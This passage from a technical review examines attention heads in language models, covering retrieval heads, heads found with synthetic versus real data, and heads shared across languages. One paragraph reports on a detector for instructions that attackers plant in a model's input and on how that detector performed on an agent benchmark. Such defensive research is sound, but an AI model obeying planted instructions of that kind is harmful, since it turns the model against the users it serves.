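If the real shift is 2, a patch that produces a shift of 1.5 or 2.5 scores 0.75. The 12 heads from the Cs-first search scored 0.96 on prompts with the Bs first. The single head from the Bs-first search scored only 0.13 on prompts with the Cs first.

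The comparison was uneven because one list had 12 heads and the other had one, and the shift to be explained was about eight times smaller with the Bs first. When every list had eight heads, scores across pairs of orders ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so some lists transferred well and others failed badly. The study is evidence that a selected list depends on the context, but it is only indirect evidence about retrieval heads, because these heads respond to counts of symbols rather than copying text, and the order changed between prompts, not within an answer.

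### How the average can stay stable

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, put the same passage at the start and end of a long document and measured how much attention each head sent from the second copy to the first. In two Qwen3 models, the scores were so consistent across documents that they used only one document to choose the heads. They then let the top 15 percent of heads attend to the whole text and restricted the others to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. After about 600 steps of further training, accuracy was close to that of the original model. Accuracy barely improved when they raised the share to 30 percent, but fell substantially when they lowered it to 10 percent. The extra training may have shifted some retrieval to the chosen heads, but the model performed well with a fixed set.

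An invented example shows how a stable average and a changing set can coexist. Suppose 10 heads are each active at 60 percent of tokens and 70 others at 10 percent, all independently. On average 13 heads are active at a time, as in Llama 3.1 8B. The expected number of active heads that two tokens share is

$$10 \times 0.6^2 + 70 \times 0.1^2 = 4.3$$

which is only a third of the set. Yet over 1,000 tokens, the standard error of each head's average is below 0.02, so the same 10 heads will come out on top practically every time.

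Which real heads are active depends on the text, as the ones that copied only "in Dolores Park" show. If a model words its answer differently after fine-tuning, the heads active at the fifth token may therefore differ from the base model's even though every head behaves as before. Comparing averages over varied texts largely avoids this, but it can miss a real change, because a head that used to copy "sandwich" and now copies "Dolores" could have the same score.

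## Do heads found or trained with synthetic data match those used on real data?

Synthetic data is text that a program or a language model has written for an experiment, such as the text in needle tests. Researchers can make as much of it as they need, and they know where each answer is. They use it to find retrieval heads and to train models on long texts. But the heads that stand out in a synthetic test may not matter for real documents, and a model that learns to retrieve from synthetic documents may use different heads from one that learns from real ones.

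### Needle-test heads on realistic questions

Zhang and colleagues tested heads by using them to search long chat histories from LongMemEval. They gave a model a question and a chat history, added up the attention that 16 chosen heads sent from the question to each exchange, and picked the five exchanges with the highest totals. The table shows the percentage of relevant exchanges found this way.

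| How they chose the heads | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| Every head in the model | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Copy score, needle tests | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused score, needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Query-focused score, Natural Questions | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| Query-focused score, LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Heads found with needle tests did much better than random heads and better than all heads together, so an artificial test can find heads that are useful on realistic conversations. Switching to the query-focused score, which measures attention from the question to the relevant passage, improved the result without changing the data. Replacing the needles with real search queries then added only 0.5 points in each model.

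Choosing heads on LongMemEval itself raised scores more, but the test used different questions from the same dataset. On BEIR, a collection of search tests from many fields, heads chosen on LongMemEval beat heads chosen on needle tests by only 0.3 points in Llama and 1.2 in Qwen. How closely the selection data resemble the final task may therefore matter more than how realistic they are.

Short tests can also replace long ones for choosing heads. In Llama, heads chosen on 32,000-token texts found 85.2 percent of the relevant LongMemEval exchanges at 128,000 tokens, compared with 85.6 percent for heads chosen at the full length. The gap was larger on a mixture of two search datasets (63.9 against 67.2).

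Zhang and colleagues used only needle tests to check whether the models need these heads. In Llama, disabling heads chosen on realistic conversations hurt performance more than disabling copying heads. The same was true in Qwen when they disabled 16 heads, but the difference was smaller when they disabled 32.

### What an artificial test can leave out

In a typical needle test, only one passage is related to the question. Real documents often contain other passages that look relevant but aren't. Suppose one head sends 0.40 of its attention to the right passage and 0.35 to a similar wrong one, while another sends 0.30 and 0.05. The first head is better at finding a needle in unrelated text, but the second is better at telling the two passages apart. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* criticises the query-focused score for not penalising attention to irrelevant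 documents.

A method that relies on heads chosen with easy synthetic examples can fail badly on harder data. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested Attention Tracker, which uses the attention of selected heads to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in a model's input. With heads selected using synthetic examples from GPT-4, the detector scored 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on a dataset of single-turn prompts, but 0.57 on AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools. A second detector fitted to the same synthetic examples scored just 0.05 higher on AgentDojo, so the choice of heads may not be the only cause of the low score.

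Realistic data can also be worse than synthetic data for finding heads. *DuoAttention* (2024) used training to decide which heads in a Mistral 7B model needed access to the whole text. Training on text with hidden passkeys identified these heads much better than training on ordinary text. This is probably because nearby words are enough to predict most words in ordinary text, so a head that retrieves distant information makes little difference to the average loss. The evaluation included passkey retrieval, though, which favored heads chosen with passkeys.

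### From English sentences to bits and robots

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, made the comparison in reverse, going from English sentences to tasks without language. The study scored each of the 192 heads in layers 24 to 29 of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, by how strongly it attended to matching words in 95 English sentences. Bektursun then built the frozen layers into systems for four artificial tasks, with small trained components to handle the input and output. The tasks were copying bits, recalling paired items, adding binary numbers and predicting the next state of a row of cells that follows a fixed rule.

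Bektursun disabled one head at a time and listed the one or two whose loss hurt performance most on each task. The lists contained five distinct heads, four of which were among the 38 with the highest English copying scores. The headline probability of this overlap occurring by chance is 0.0013, but it leaves out the fifth head, which ranked 114th. Including that head raises the probability to 0.006. A more cautious test, which allows for having tried several scores and cut-offs, gives 0.013 but also leaves out the fifth head. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure alone would indicate.

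Disabling the four heads together raised the error rate on bit copying from 0.22 to 0.43, where guessing would give 0.5. On paired recall, the error rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, although disabling one of the four had done more damage to that task than disabling any other single head. Bektursun's explanation is that a newly trained version of the system had learned to use other heads for the same job. Patching single heads also failed to transfer the right answer from one input to another. The heads were involved in the tasks, but there was no evidence that any of them performed the same computation on bits as on English words.

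Layer 26 also served as part of a controller for a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. In one trained controller, disabling head 28, which had a high copying score, lowered the success rate from 63 to 10 percent over 30 attempts. Disabling a head with a low copying score lowered it to 47 percent. Disabling head 28 did more damage in all five training runs, but by an average factor of only 1.8.

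Three other heads in the layer did more damage than head 28. Across the layer's 32 heads, those with higher English copying scores tended to do less damage, with a correlation of 0.37. A high score on English text made a head somewhat more likely to matter for the artificial tasks, but it was a poor guide to which heads in layer 26 the robot controller needed.

### Training on artificial documents

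Zhao and colleagues tested whether training on synthetic data involves the same attention heads as training on real data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. In the main experiments, they trained only the attention matrices, using low-rank updates.

The experiments used three tasks. In MDQA, one paragraph among many contains the answer. In MuSiQue, the model has to combine three facts from different paragraphs. In the citation task, it has to identify which two of ten documents support a statement.

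For each task, they varied the realism of the needle and its surroundings separately. In the two question-answering tasks, the needles contained either real names or four-character codes. The surroundings were either paragraphs written by a language model or repeated filler, such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." For the citation task, they rephrased or simplified the statements and surrounded the evidence with related statements or filler.

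They also made symbolic versions with almost no natural language. For MuSiQue, the model had to look up a code in one dictionary, use it to find the next dictionary, and repeat this until it reached the answer. For citation, it had to find a four-character string that appeared in two lists.

The table gives Llama's results on the real tasks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

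| Training data | MDQA | MuSiQue | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Symbolic | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

More realistic data did not reliably produce better models. On MDQA, Llama did worse after fine-tuning on either version with real names than it did without fine-tuning, and the best synthetic version used codes. This may be because a model can sometimes answer questions about real people and places from memory, so training on them does less to teach it retrieval.

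### Which heads do real and artificial data share?

Zhao and colleagues listed every head with a positive copy score in each fine-tuned model. These are the results for Llama on MuSiQue:

| Training data | Heads on list | Share also on the real-data list | Share of the real-data list covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 129 | | | 0.45 |
| Real names, filler | 112 | 76% | 66% | 0.41 |
| Real names, written paragraphs | 94 | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |
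| Codes, filler | 74 | 82% | 47% | 0.34 |
| Symbolic | 100 | 87% | 67% | 0.32 |
| Real, limited range of questions | 55 | 96% | 41% | 0.32 |
| Codes, written paragraphs | 67 | 87% | 45% | 0.29 |

The paper's main text gives 74 heads for the symbolic model, but its appendix gives 100 for that model and 74 for the one trained on codes and filler.

The real-data list contained 76 to 87 percent of the heads on each synthetic list, compared with about 13 percent expected for a random list. But the synthetic lists each contained only 45 to 67 percent of the heads on the real-data list. Training on synthetic data therefore mostly engaged heads that training on real data also engaged, but it missed many of the heads on the real-data list.

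Synthetic data sometimes engaged more heads than real data. In Mistral, all five synthetic versions of MuSiQue produced lists of 126 to 178 heads, compared with 111 for the real data. In Llama, simplified statements surrounded by related ones produced 65 heads for the citation task, compared with 48 for the real data.

Zhao and colleagues scored each model on the kind of data it was trained on. A head could be missing from the list for a model trained on synthetic data because training had not engaged it, or because the synthetic questions did not require it. Scoring every model on the same real questions would separate these explanations. A list from the original Llama would also help, since many of the heads may have been retrieving information before any of this training.

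The symbolic model covered more of the real-data list than any other synthetic model, but its F1 was only 0.32. The lists don't record how strongly each head copies. Cosine similarity, which accounts for this, was above 0.66 between the real tasks and their synthetic versions, except for the symbolic versions of MuSiQue and citation.

### Does the overlap predict performance?

Zhao and colleagues report that models covering more of the real-data list generally did better on the real task. In Llama, the Spearman correlation was 1.00 for citation, 0.75 for MuSiQue and 0.22 for MDQA. In Mistral, the correlations were 0.82, 0.40 and 0.16.

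The Llama correlations include the real-data model itself, which has the highest F1 on each task and, by definition, covers its own list of heads completely. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.60 on MuSiQue and −0.12 on MDQA. It stays at 1.00 for citation, but with only five models left.

The correlations also changed when Zhao and colleagues trained Llama's feed-forward blocks as well as its attention matrices, to 0.58 for citation, 0.36 for MuSiQue and 0.60 for MDQA. Cosine similarity was also strongly related to performance, but models with similar values could still perform very differently. Overlap with the real-data heads is a useful sign that training on synthetic data has worked, but these results vary too much for it to replace a test on the real task.

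### Similar tasks, similar heads

Head scores differed greatly between tasks even when all the data were real. The table gives the cosine similarity between the scores for different tasks. The citation task has two sets of scores, one for copying the document's number and one for attending to the text that supports the statement.

| Comparison | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA and MuSiQue | 0.84 | 0.87 |
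| MDQA and copying the document number | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MuSiQue and copying the document number | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| MDQA and attending to the supporting text | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| MuSiQue and attending to the supporting text | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The two question-answering tasks used similar heads, although one requires a single fact and the other requires three. A needle test that asks for a literal copy may therefore be a reasonable way to identify the heads used for question answering, but a poor way to identify those that find supporting evidence.

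Each task had its own fine-tuned model, so these figures reflect differences between the tasks and possibly also differences caused by training. The scores for supporting text also use the looser "insight" definition, which may explain some of the difference.

### Transplanting heads from the real-data model

Even if two models use the same heads, the heads may work better in one of them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with cross-model patching, which replaces a head's output in one model with the same head's output in another model running on the same text. They patched outputs from the real-data model into each synthetic-data model while it read a real question, then let that model answer without further patching.

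They patched heads from both models' lists, heads that were only on the real-data list, and random heads, using the same number of each. Some of the results for Llama were:

| Task and synthetic training data | No patch | Shared heads | Heads only on the real-data list | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA, symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| MDQA, codes and filler | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
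| MDQA, real names and filler | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue, symbolic | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| MuSiQue, codes and written paragraphs | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Citation, rephrased and related statements | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

On MDQA, patching the shared heads' outputs from the real-data model into the symbolic model raised its F1 from 0.48 to 0.73, about three-quarters of the way to the real-data model's 0.82. The symbolic model already used these heads, but their outputs lacked something useful that was present in the real-data model.

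Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may be the cause. If training on artificial text changes the output those layers pass to the retrieval heads, the heads could learn to work well on artificial text and still fail on real text.

In Llama, patching shared heads worked better than patching random heads in 13 of the 17 combinations of task and training data, worse in three and equally well in one. In four combinations, patching the shared heads made the model worse than leaving it alone. In the third row of the table, patching random heads raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.70, so outputs from a much better model can apparently help even when they don't come from heads chosen for retrieval. Zhao and colleagues give only one result for random heads in each row, so it isn't clear how much the result would change with another random set.

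The result for symbolic training on MDQA did not hold in the other settings either. In Mistral, patching the shared heads lowered F1 from 0.15 to 0.02, and patching the other two sets lowered it just as much. In the version of Llama with trained feed-forward blocks, patching the shared heads lowered F1 from 0.46 to 0.33, while patching random heads raised it to 0.52. Across all the tasks in that version, patching the heads found only on the real-data list gave the best result more often than patching the shared heads did.

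An ablation test gives more consistent evidence that the high-scoring heads matter. In both models, disabling them reduced performance more than disabling the same number of random heads did, on average, across three random sets. The transplants show that the same head can be more useful after one kind of training than another, but they don't reliably identify the heads responsible for the difference.

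### Artificial data before real text

Artificial data can also shape heads before a model has seen ordinary text. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, looked for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "a b c" and later reaches "a b" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "c" and copies it. The researchers trained small 144-head models on one kind of data, then reset everything tied to the vocabulary and trained the models on English.

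Some models were first trained on English text with each word replaced by its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They formed induction heads and reused them when later trained on English. Four of the same heads passed the threshold in all three English training runs. Other models were first trained on an artificial language made only of brackets that had to close correctly. They formed no induction heads until they were trained on English, and the heads then appeared in different places in each run. The structure of the artificial data therefore affected when and where induction heads formed.

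Fittschen and colleagues also built an induction circuit by hand, using measurements from a model trained on English but none of its weights. After training on 30 million words of English, a model that started with this circuit did as well as one that had started with English training. So most of the early benefit came from the circuit's function rather than from knowledge of English. After 300 million words, the benefit of starting with English training had almost disappeared, because models that started without it had formed induction heads too.

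The bracket language may still produce useful heads other than those that help copy repeated patterns. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found that heads formed during training on formal languages remained crucial for tests of English syntax. This doesn't conflict with the result from Fittschen and colleagues, who looked only for heads involved in copying.

Heads that a model learns for an artificial task can also be fairly specific to it. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small model on simple stories mixed with questions about a secret code hidden earlier in the text. In one training run, disabling four heads lowered accuracy on the code questions from 84 to 15 percent. Disabling them also raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82, but disabling four other heads in the same layer raised it almost as much, to 1.80.

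Adding artificial data to ordinary pretraining can raise heads' scores without making the model rely on them more. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added data designed to encourage induction heads. The heads became more active, but the models did not consistently become better at learning from examples in the prompt. Disabling the strongest induction heads caused the largest relative loss in models trained only on natural text. The added data seem to have spread the same ability over more heads, so losing a few mattered less.

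## Are the same heads used in different languages?

Translating a needle test changes almost every token but leaves the task the same. A head that copies text regardless of its words should therefore copy it in any language the model can read.

Patel and colleagues ran needle tests in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans on three instruction-tuned models. They translated three English needles and their questions with Google Translate and hid each needle in Wikipedia text in the same language. They ran 600 tests in each language. The table covers every head that passed their cut-off of 0.01 in at least one language.

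| Languages in which the head retrieved | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 117 (57.6%) | 84 (45.9%) | 88 (41.5%) |
| Four | 30 (14.8%) | 22 (12.0%) | 23 (10.8%) |
| Three | 8 (3.9%) | 29 (15.8%) | 17 (8.0%) |
| Two | 21 (10.3%) | 26 (14.2%) | 29 (13.7%) |
| One | 27 (13.3%) | 22 (12.0%) | 55 (25.9%) |
| Total | 203 | 183 | 212 |

### What 117 out of 203 means

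Qwen's total of 203 is larger than the number of retrieval heads in any single language. Counting each head once for every language it retrieved in gives

$$5 \times 117 + 4 \times 30 + 3 \times 8 + 2 \times 21 + 27 = 798$$

or about 160 heads per language. The 117 heads that retrieved in all five languages are therefore 73 percent of an average language's list. Two languages had about 140 heads in common on average, an overlap of 87 percent, while random lists of 160 would share about 33. The same calculation gives overlaps of about 81 percent for Llama and 79 percent for Phi. Sharing between any two languages was thus much higher than the headline figures of 42 to 58 percent might suggest.

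The headline share can only fall, or at best stay the same, as languages are added. If $R_i$ is the set of retrieval heads in language $i$, the share is

$$\frac{|R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n|}{|R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n|}$$

Adding a language can lower this fraction or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because a new language can only remove heads from the numerator and add heads to the denominator. If a sixth language used 110 of the 117 shared heads and 10 heads that no other language used, the share would drop to 110/213, or 52 percent. Figures from studies with different numbers of languages are therefore not comparable.

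Patel and colleagues also tested Qwen on seven languages, leaving out Afrikaans and adding Hindi, Dutch and Arabic. The proportion of shared heads fell, and the proportion of heads that retrieved in only one language rose. Adding languages doesn't necessarily raise the one-language proportion, because a head that retrieved in only one language may also retrieve in a new one. The rise could reflect real specialisation, but it could also be due to chance, because each extra language gives weak heads another opportunity to pass a low cut-off.

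### Reasons a head might look specific or shared

The cut-off is so low that a head makes the list if it copies the whole needle in only 6 of 600 tests, and a tiny difference in score can make a head look specific to one language.

The model's ability in each language matters too, because a head scores only when the model writes the needle's tokens. Suppose a model reports the needle in 95 percent of English tests and 40 percent of Swahili tests. Every head's Swahili score would be less than half its English score, even if the heads worked identically whenever the model succeeded. In Phi, 43 of the 55 one-language heads were specific to English, compared with 10 of 27 in Qwen and 13 of 22 in Llama. Phi may have retrieval heads that work only in English, or it may be worse at retrieval in the other languages. Scoring heads only on tests that the model passes in every language would help distinguish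 these explanations.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models share more heads across languages if they were trained on more non-English text. The three models fall in the order this predicts. By their estimates, Qwen saw at least 7 trillion non-English tokens, Llama about 750 billion and Phi about 340 billion. But three models would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and these models also differ in size and training methods. The pattern doesn't hold for the proportion of non-English text, which was higher for Phi (about 10 percent) than for Llama (about 5 percent).

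Tokenisation can also affect the scores. Tokenisers often split words from less common languages into more pieces, and Patel and colleagues let the models write at most 50 tokens. If a Swahili needle took 60 tokens, no head could score above 50/60, or 0.83, on it.

The translated needles also differ in meaning. Because of a typo in one English needle, Mr Green can't "dive a car". In the German and Chinese versions he can't drive, while the Afrikaans and Swahili versions still refer to diving. If a model corrects such an error in its answer, its words no longer match the needle, and the heads lose credit.

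Names could make heads look more widely shared than they are. "WMO", "Chaoyang" and "Green" appear unchanged in the English, German, Afrikaans and Swahili needles. A head that copied only one name token from each 30-token needle would score 0.03, enough to pass in all four languages. Copying names can't explain the heads that also retrieved in Chinese, because all these names are in Chinese characters in the Chinese needles. The 117 heads in Qwen are therefore fairly strong evidence of copying that doesn't depend on particular words.

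### Reading one language and writing another

Patel and colleagues used their cross-language score to find *retrieval-transition heads*, which attend to evidence in one language while the model writes the answer in another. For example, such a head attends to "walk" in an English needle as the model writes the German word "Spaziergang". The needle was in English for most tests and in Chinese when the answer was in English.

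The partial overlap with ordinary retrieval heads in English also appears in the other languages. Qwen's two top-15 lists shared six heads for Chinese, two each for German and Swahili, and none for Afrikaans. The top-50 lists shared 25 to 30. The strongest transition heads were mostly in layers 14 to 23, while 18 of the top 50 retrieval heads were in the last three of the model's 28 layers. This would make sense if later layers have to turn the English information into a German word.

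The rankings of transition heads were similar across output languages, with correlations typically between 0.61 and 0.95. Some of this similarity may arise because the tests for German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans all used the same English sentences as needles. Using GPT-4.1 instead of the original model to match words between languages changed only two of the top 15 heads for Chinese and none of the top 15 for English.

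### Disabling the heads in each language

Patel and colleagues masked 25 of these heads at a time to test whether the models need them. The question and answer were in the same language, so the tasks required no translation. The table shows Llama's accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

| Heads masked | English | Chinese | German | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
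| None | 73.2 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 48.0 |
| Random | 69.2 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 27.2 |
| Retrieval | 56.0 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 18.8 |
| Retrieval-transition | 3.6 | 5.6 | 15.2 | 2.4 |

The masking results for Swahili and English don't show which language relies more on retrieval heads, because the comparison depends on how the loss is measured. Masking retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 29.2 points in Swahili and 17.2 in English, while masking random heads lowered it by 20.8 points in Swahili and 4.0 in English. The additional loss from masking retrieval heads was therefore larger in English, at 13.2 points compared with 8.4 in Swahili. As a share of the accuracy left after random masking, the additional loss was larger in Swahili, at 31 percent compared with 19 percent in English.

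The random results are also unstable. When Patel and colleagues masked only 15 heads, Swahili accuracy stayed at 48.0 percent if those were retrieval heads but fell to 28.4 percent if they were chosen at random. The random set may have included a head that the model relies on heavily in Swahili. Qwen's Swahili results are even harder to use, because it solved only 6.4 percent of the problems with no heads masked.

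Masking transition heads has far too large an effect to attribute to an unlucky random set. Patel and colleagues take the collapse in English as a sign that the model's reasoning passes through a form that doesn't depend on the output language. But the model may instead need these heads for writing in general, since masking them often made Qwen's answers incoherent. On German questions from a multiple-choice test that Qwen got wrong both with transition heads masked and with retrieval heads masked, 64 percent of answers were incoherent without the transition heads and 13 percent without the retrieval heads. A language model classified the errors, and it agreed with a human on 39 of 50 answers.

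The damage was smaller when Llama only had to find a short answer in a passage. On XQuAD, a multilingual reading test, its German score fell from 31.1 to 29.4 without the transition heads and to 26.1 without the retrieval heads. The model could still write German, so the transition heads seem to matter most for long chains of reasoning. Random heads from the same middle layers would be a better control for damage unrelated to language.

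### The same translation heads for 20 language pairs

Translation involves choosing the right language and expressing the right meaning. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for each. They gave models five example translations and a new sentence to translate, with no instructions. They also made two corrupted versions of this prompt. In one, the example translations were in a mixture of languages. In the other, they were in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences.

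They then patched each head's average output from normal prompts into the corrupted run. If $p$ is the probability of the correct next token, the head's effect is

$$\Delta = \log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{corrupted}}$$

A head that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 has an effect of $\log 4$, or 1.39. The effect was measured at the token where predictions from the normal and corrupted prompts differed most. Heads that raised the probability after the first corruption are called *language heads*, and those that raised it after the second are called *translation heads*.

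Fewer than 1 percent of heads had a large effect on translation, and these were largely the same across 20 translation directions, including ones with Swahili and Wolof. All 20 directions were to or from English, so the result may not extend to translation between, say, Wolof and Hindi. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 5 percent of language heads and the top 5 percent of translation heads overlapped by 23 percent (a Jaccard similarity of 0.13), which is low but above the 5 percent expected by chance.

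Lasnier and colleagues also made a model translate without instructions by adding the average outputs of about 1 percent of heads from each group. It translated almost as well as when they asked it to. The outputs of translation heads also worked in other translation directions with little loss of quality. This is stronger evidence of a shared function than a high score in several languages, because the same outputs had the same effect in different directions.

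The model uses largely the same language heads for every output language, but their outputs have to differ for it to write French in one case and Hindi in another.

In other work on translation, the amount of head sharing between languages depends on how it is measured. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, describe heads that map source-language words to target-language words, which resemble retrieval-transition heads. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, compared translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian, using sentences that require earlier context. For example, to translate "it" into German, a model needs the gender of the noun that "it" refers to.

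For gender, the heads with the highest attention to the relevant words were mostly the same across the four languages. There was much less overlap among the heads that improved accuracy when Maka and colleagues forced them to attend to those words. Head 9 in layer 14 of EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the English pronoun, but raising or lowering this attention had no significant effect on accuracy. Attention scores alone could therefore overstate how much of the mechanism the languages share. The accuracy test shows only whether more attention would help, so it can't establish whether the model already depends on the head.

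### Verb endings in 29 languages

Researchers can compare heads across languages that require different amounts of subject-verb agreement. Spanish verbs change with the subject ("yo como", "tú comes"), Swedish verbs don't, and English verbs change only in the third person singular ("she eats"). In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested six models from five families to see whether each uses the same heads for this agreement across 29 languages.

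Each prompt gave a verb, asked for its present tense and ended with a pronoun. They ran the model with one pronoun, then patched each head's output into a run with a different pronoun. If $D$ is the logit of the first pronoun's verb form minus that of the second's, the head's score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

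Suppose $D$ is 4 with "yo" and −4 with "tú". If patching one head's output from the "yo" run into the "tú" run raises $D$ to −2, the head has recovered 2/8, or 0.25, of the difference.

Across pairs of languages whose verb endings change, the heads' scores had an average correlation of 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the change of pronoun. One language's scores therefore account for about a third of the variation in another's, and some of the rest may be noise.

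Gidi and colleagues dealt with two of the problems in the needle tests by using only verbs whose two forms differed in the last token, and only prompts that the model answered correctly. These restrictions control for tokenisation and ability but exclude words such as the Spanish "conozco" and "conoces", which split into different pieces. The results therefore describe only part of what a model does with grammar, namely successful conjugation of verbs that meet the token condition.

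Languages whose verb endings change with the subject resembled one another more than they resembled Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, whose verbs don't change. In all six models, English was closer to the first group when the verb had to change than when it didn't. This comparison keeps the language and tokenizer the same. But when the verb doesn't change, both pronouns lead to the same word, so patching has less to restore, and this weaker signal would also lower the correlation.

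The evidence that these heads behave alike is weaker than it looks. For heads among the top 20 in both languages, Gidi and colleagues compared how attention was divided between the pronoun, the verb and everything else, and found an average similarity of about 0.93. But their average figures for languages with and without changing endings, which they describe as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98. With only three broad categories, even heads with different roles can look alike.

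They also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found no consistent change in similarity between languages. This doesn't show that the heads stayed the same, because tuning could have changed the heads used for every language at once.

### Resolving names and forming the past tense

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared English and Chinese versions of the name task, with sentences like the one about John and Mary. They recorded how often each head in BLOOM 560M, a small multilingual model, made a large contribution. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages. The correlation was 0.48 between the English name task and an English past-tense task, so a good part of the similarity between languages probably comes from heads that are active in many tasks.

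Path patching gave more specific evidence that mostly the same heads detected the repeated name, reduced attention to it and copied the other name in both languages. These heads keep their place in the sequence of steps as well as their importance.

The past-tense task tests a case where English and Chinese grammar differ. The verb changes form in English, as in "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked", but stays the same in Chinese. In Qwen2 0.5B, three heads in layer 21 promoted the right verb in both languages. Disabling them lowered the correct verb's rank among possible next words by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. Disabling two heads in layer 19 that promoted past-tense forms moved present-tense verbs up by 83 places in English but hardly affected Chinese.

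Zhang, Yu and colleagues could use path patching only on the English version, because Chinese has no pair of verb forms to contrast. The search could therefore find heads used for English tense but not heads used only for Chinese. On the Chinese task, the model's top prediction was correct for only about a quarter of the verbs.

### Searching for language-specific heads

Some studies set out to find heads that matter for one language in particular. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, gave each head a gate $m_h$ that multiplies its output and equals 1 in the normal model. Using Wikipedia text in each language, they scored heads by

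$$\text{importance}_h = \operatorname{mean}_x \left( \left| m_h \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h} \right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left[ \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial m_h} < 0 \right] \right)$$

where $L$ is the loss. If the slope is −0.2, closing the gate would raise the loss by roughly 0.2. The second factor ignores texts on which the model would do better without the head.

They first set aside *language-general* heads, which scored highly in every language, and then took the top 2 percent of the rest for each language. This procedure favors heads whose scores differ between languages. Suppose English and Hindi depend equally on the same 40 heads, and noise alone determines which 20 score highest in each language. The two lists would share about ten heads. Removing those would leave about ten "English" heads and ten "Hindi" heads, although all 20 matter equally for both languages.

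Disabling the heads can reveal this mistake, because on new text the ten "English" heads would do just as much damage to Hindi. Liu, Song and colleagues found that predictions in almost every language worsened most when that language's own heads were disabled. In Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, disabling the Chinese heads raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each token, from 8.7 to 14.1 on Chinese text. Disabling random heads raised it only to 8.9. These results suggest that the differences are at least partly real, though the heads were both selected and tested on Wikipedia text. They don't show which language depends most on its own heads, because tokenizers divide languages into pieces that are not equally hard to predict.

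The same study also found substantial overlap between languages. The language-general heads made up about 1 percent of all heads in Aya and 5 percent in Llama 3.2 3B. They came from lists of the top 4 percent of heads for each language in Aya and the top 19 percent in Llama, so about a quarter of each list was common to all ten languages tested. Disabling the language-general heads lowered average summary quality from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, while disabling random heads made little difference.

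Some heads that are important in English may also help to choose the output language, like the language heads in translation. Mistral 7B often summarised non-English articles in English. Disabling between 1 and 5 percent of its heads, chosen for their importance in English, raised the share of Vietnamese articles it summarised in Vietnamese from 35 to 100 percent.

Testing heads one at a time can make some look specialized by chance. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, masked each of the 384 heads in the last 12 layers of Aya and asked the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected accuracy in only one language. But if each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 19 heads would seem to matter in each language by chance, and the two sets would be mostly different. On one question about uranium, masking any of eight heads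 produced the same wrong answer, probably because the model was already close to giving that answer and a small disturbance was enough.

### What the labels can support

In the needle tests, a head counts as "shared" if it scores above a low cut-off in every language tested. To test whether such a head does the same job in each language, a researcher could insert its output from an English prompt into a matching Swahili prompt and check whether the answer changes as expected. The translation experiments come closest to this, but they moved the outputs of groups of heads rather than single heads.

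A claim that a head is specific to one language needs a different test. The model should do the task about equally well in the languages compared. Disabling the head should then reduce performance more in that language than in the others, after subtracting the drop from disabling random heads in the same layer. The effect should be measured on text not used to select the head.

A head can be called language-specific only relative to the languages tested. A head that looks specific to Afrikaans when tested against English, German, Chinese and Swahili might also work in Dutch, a close relative of Afrikaans. Patel and colleagues' seven-language test couldn't show this because it added Dutch but left out Afrikaans.

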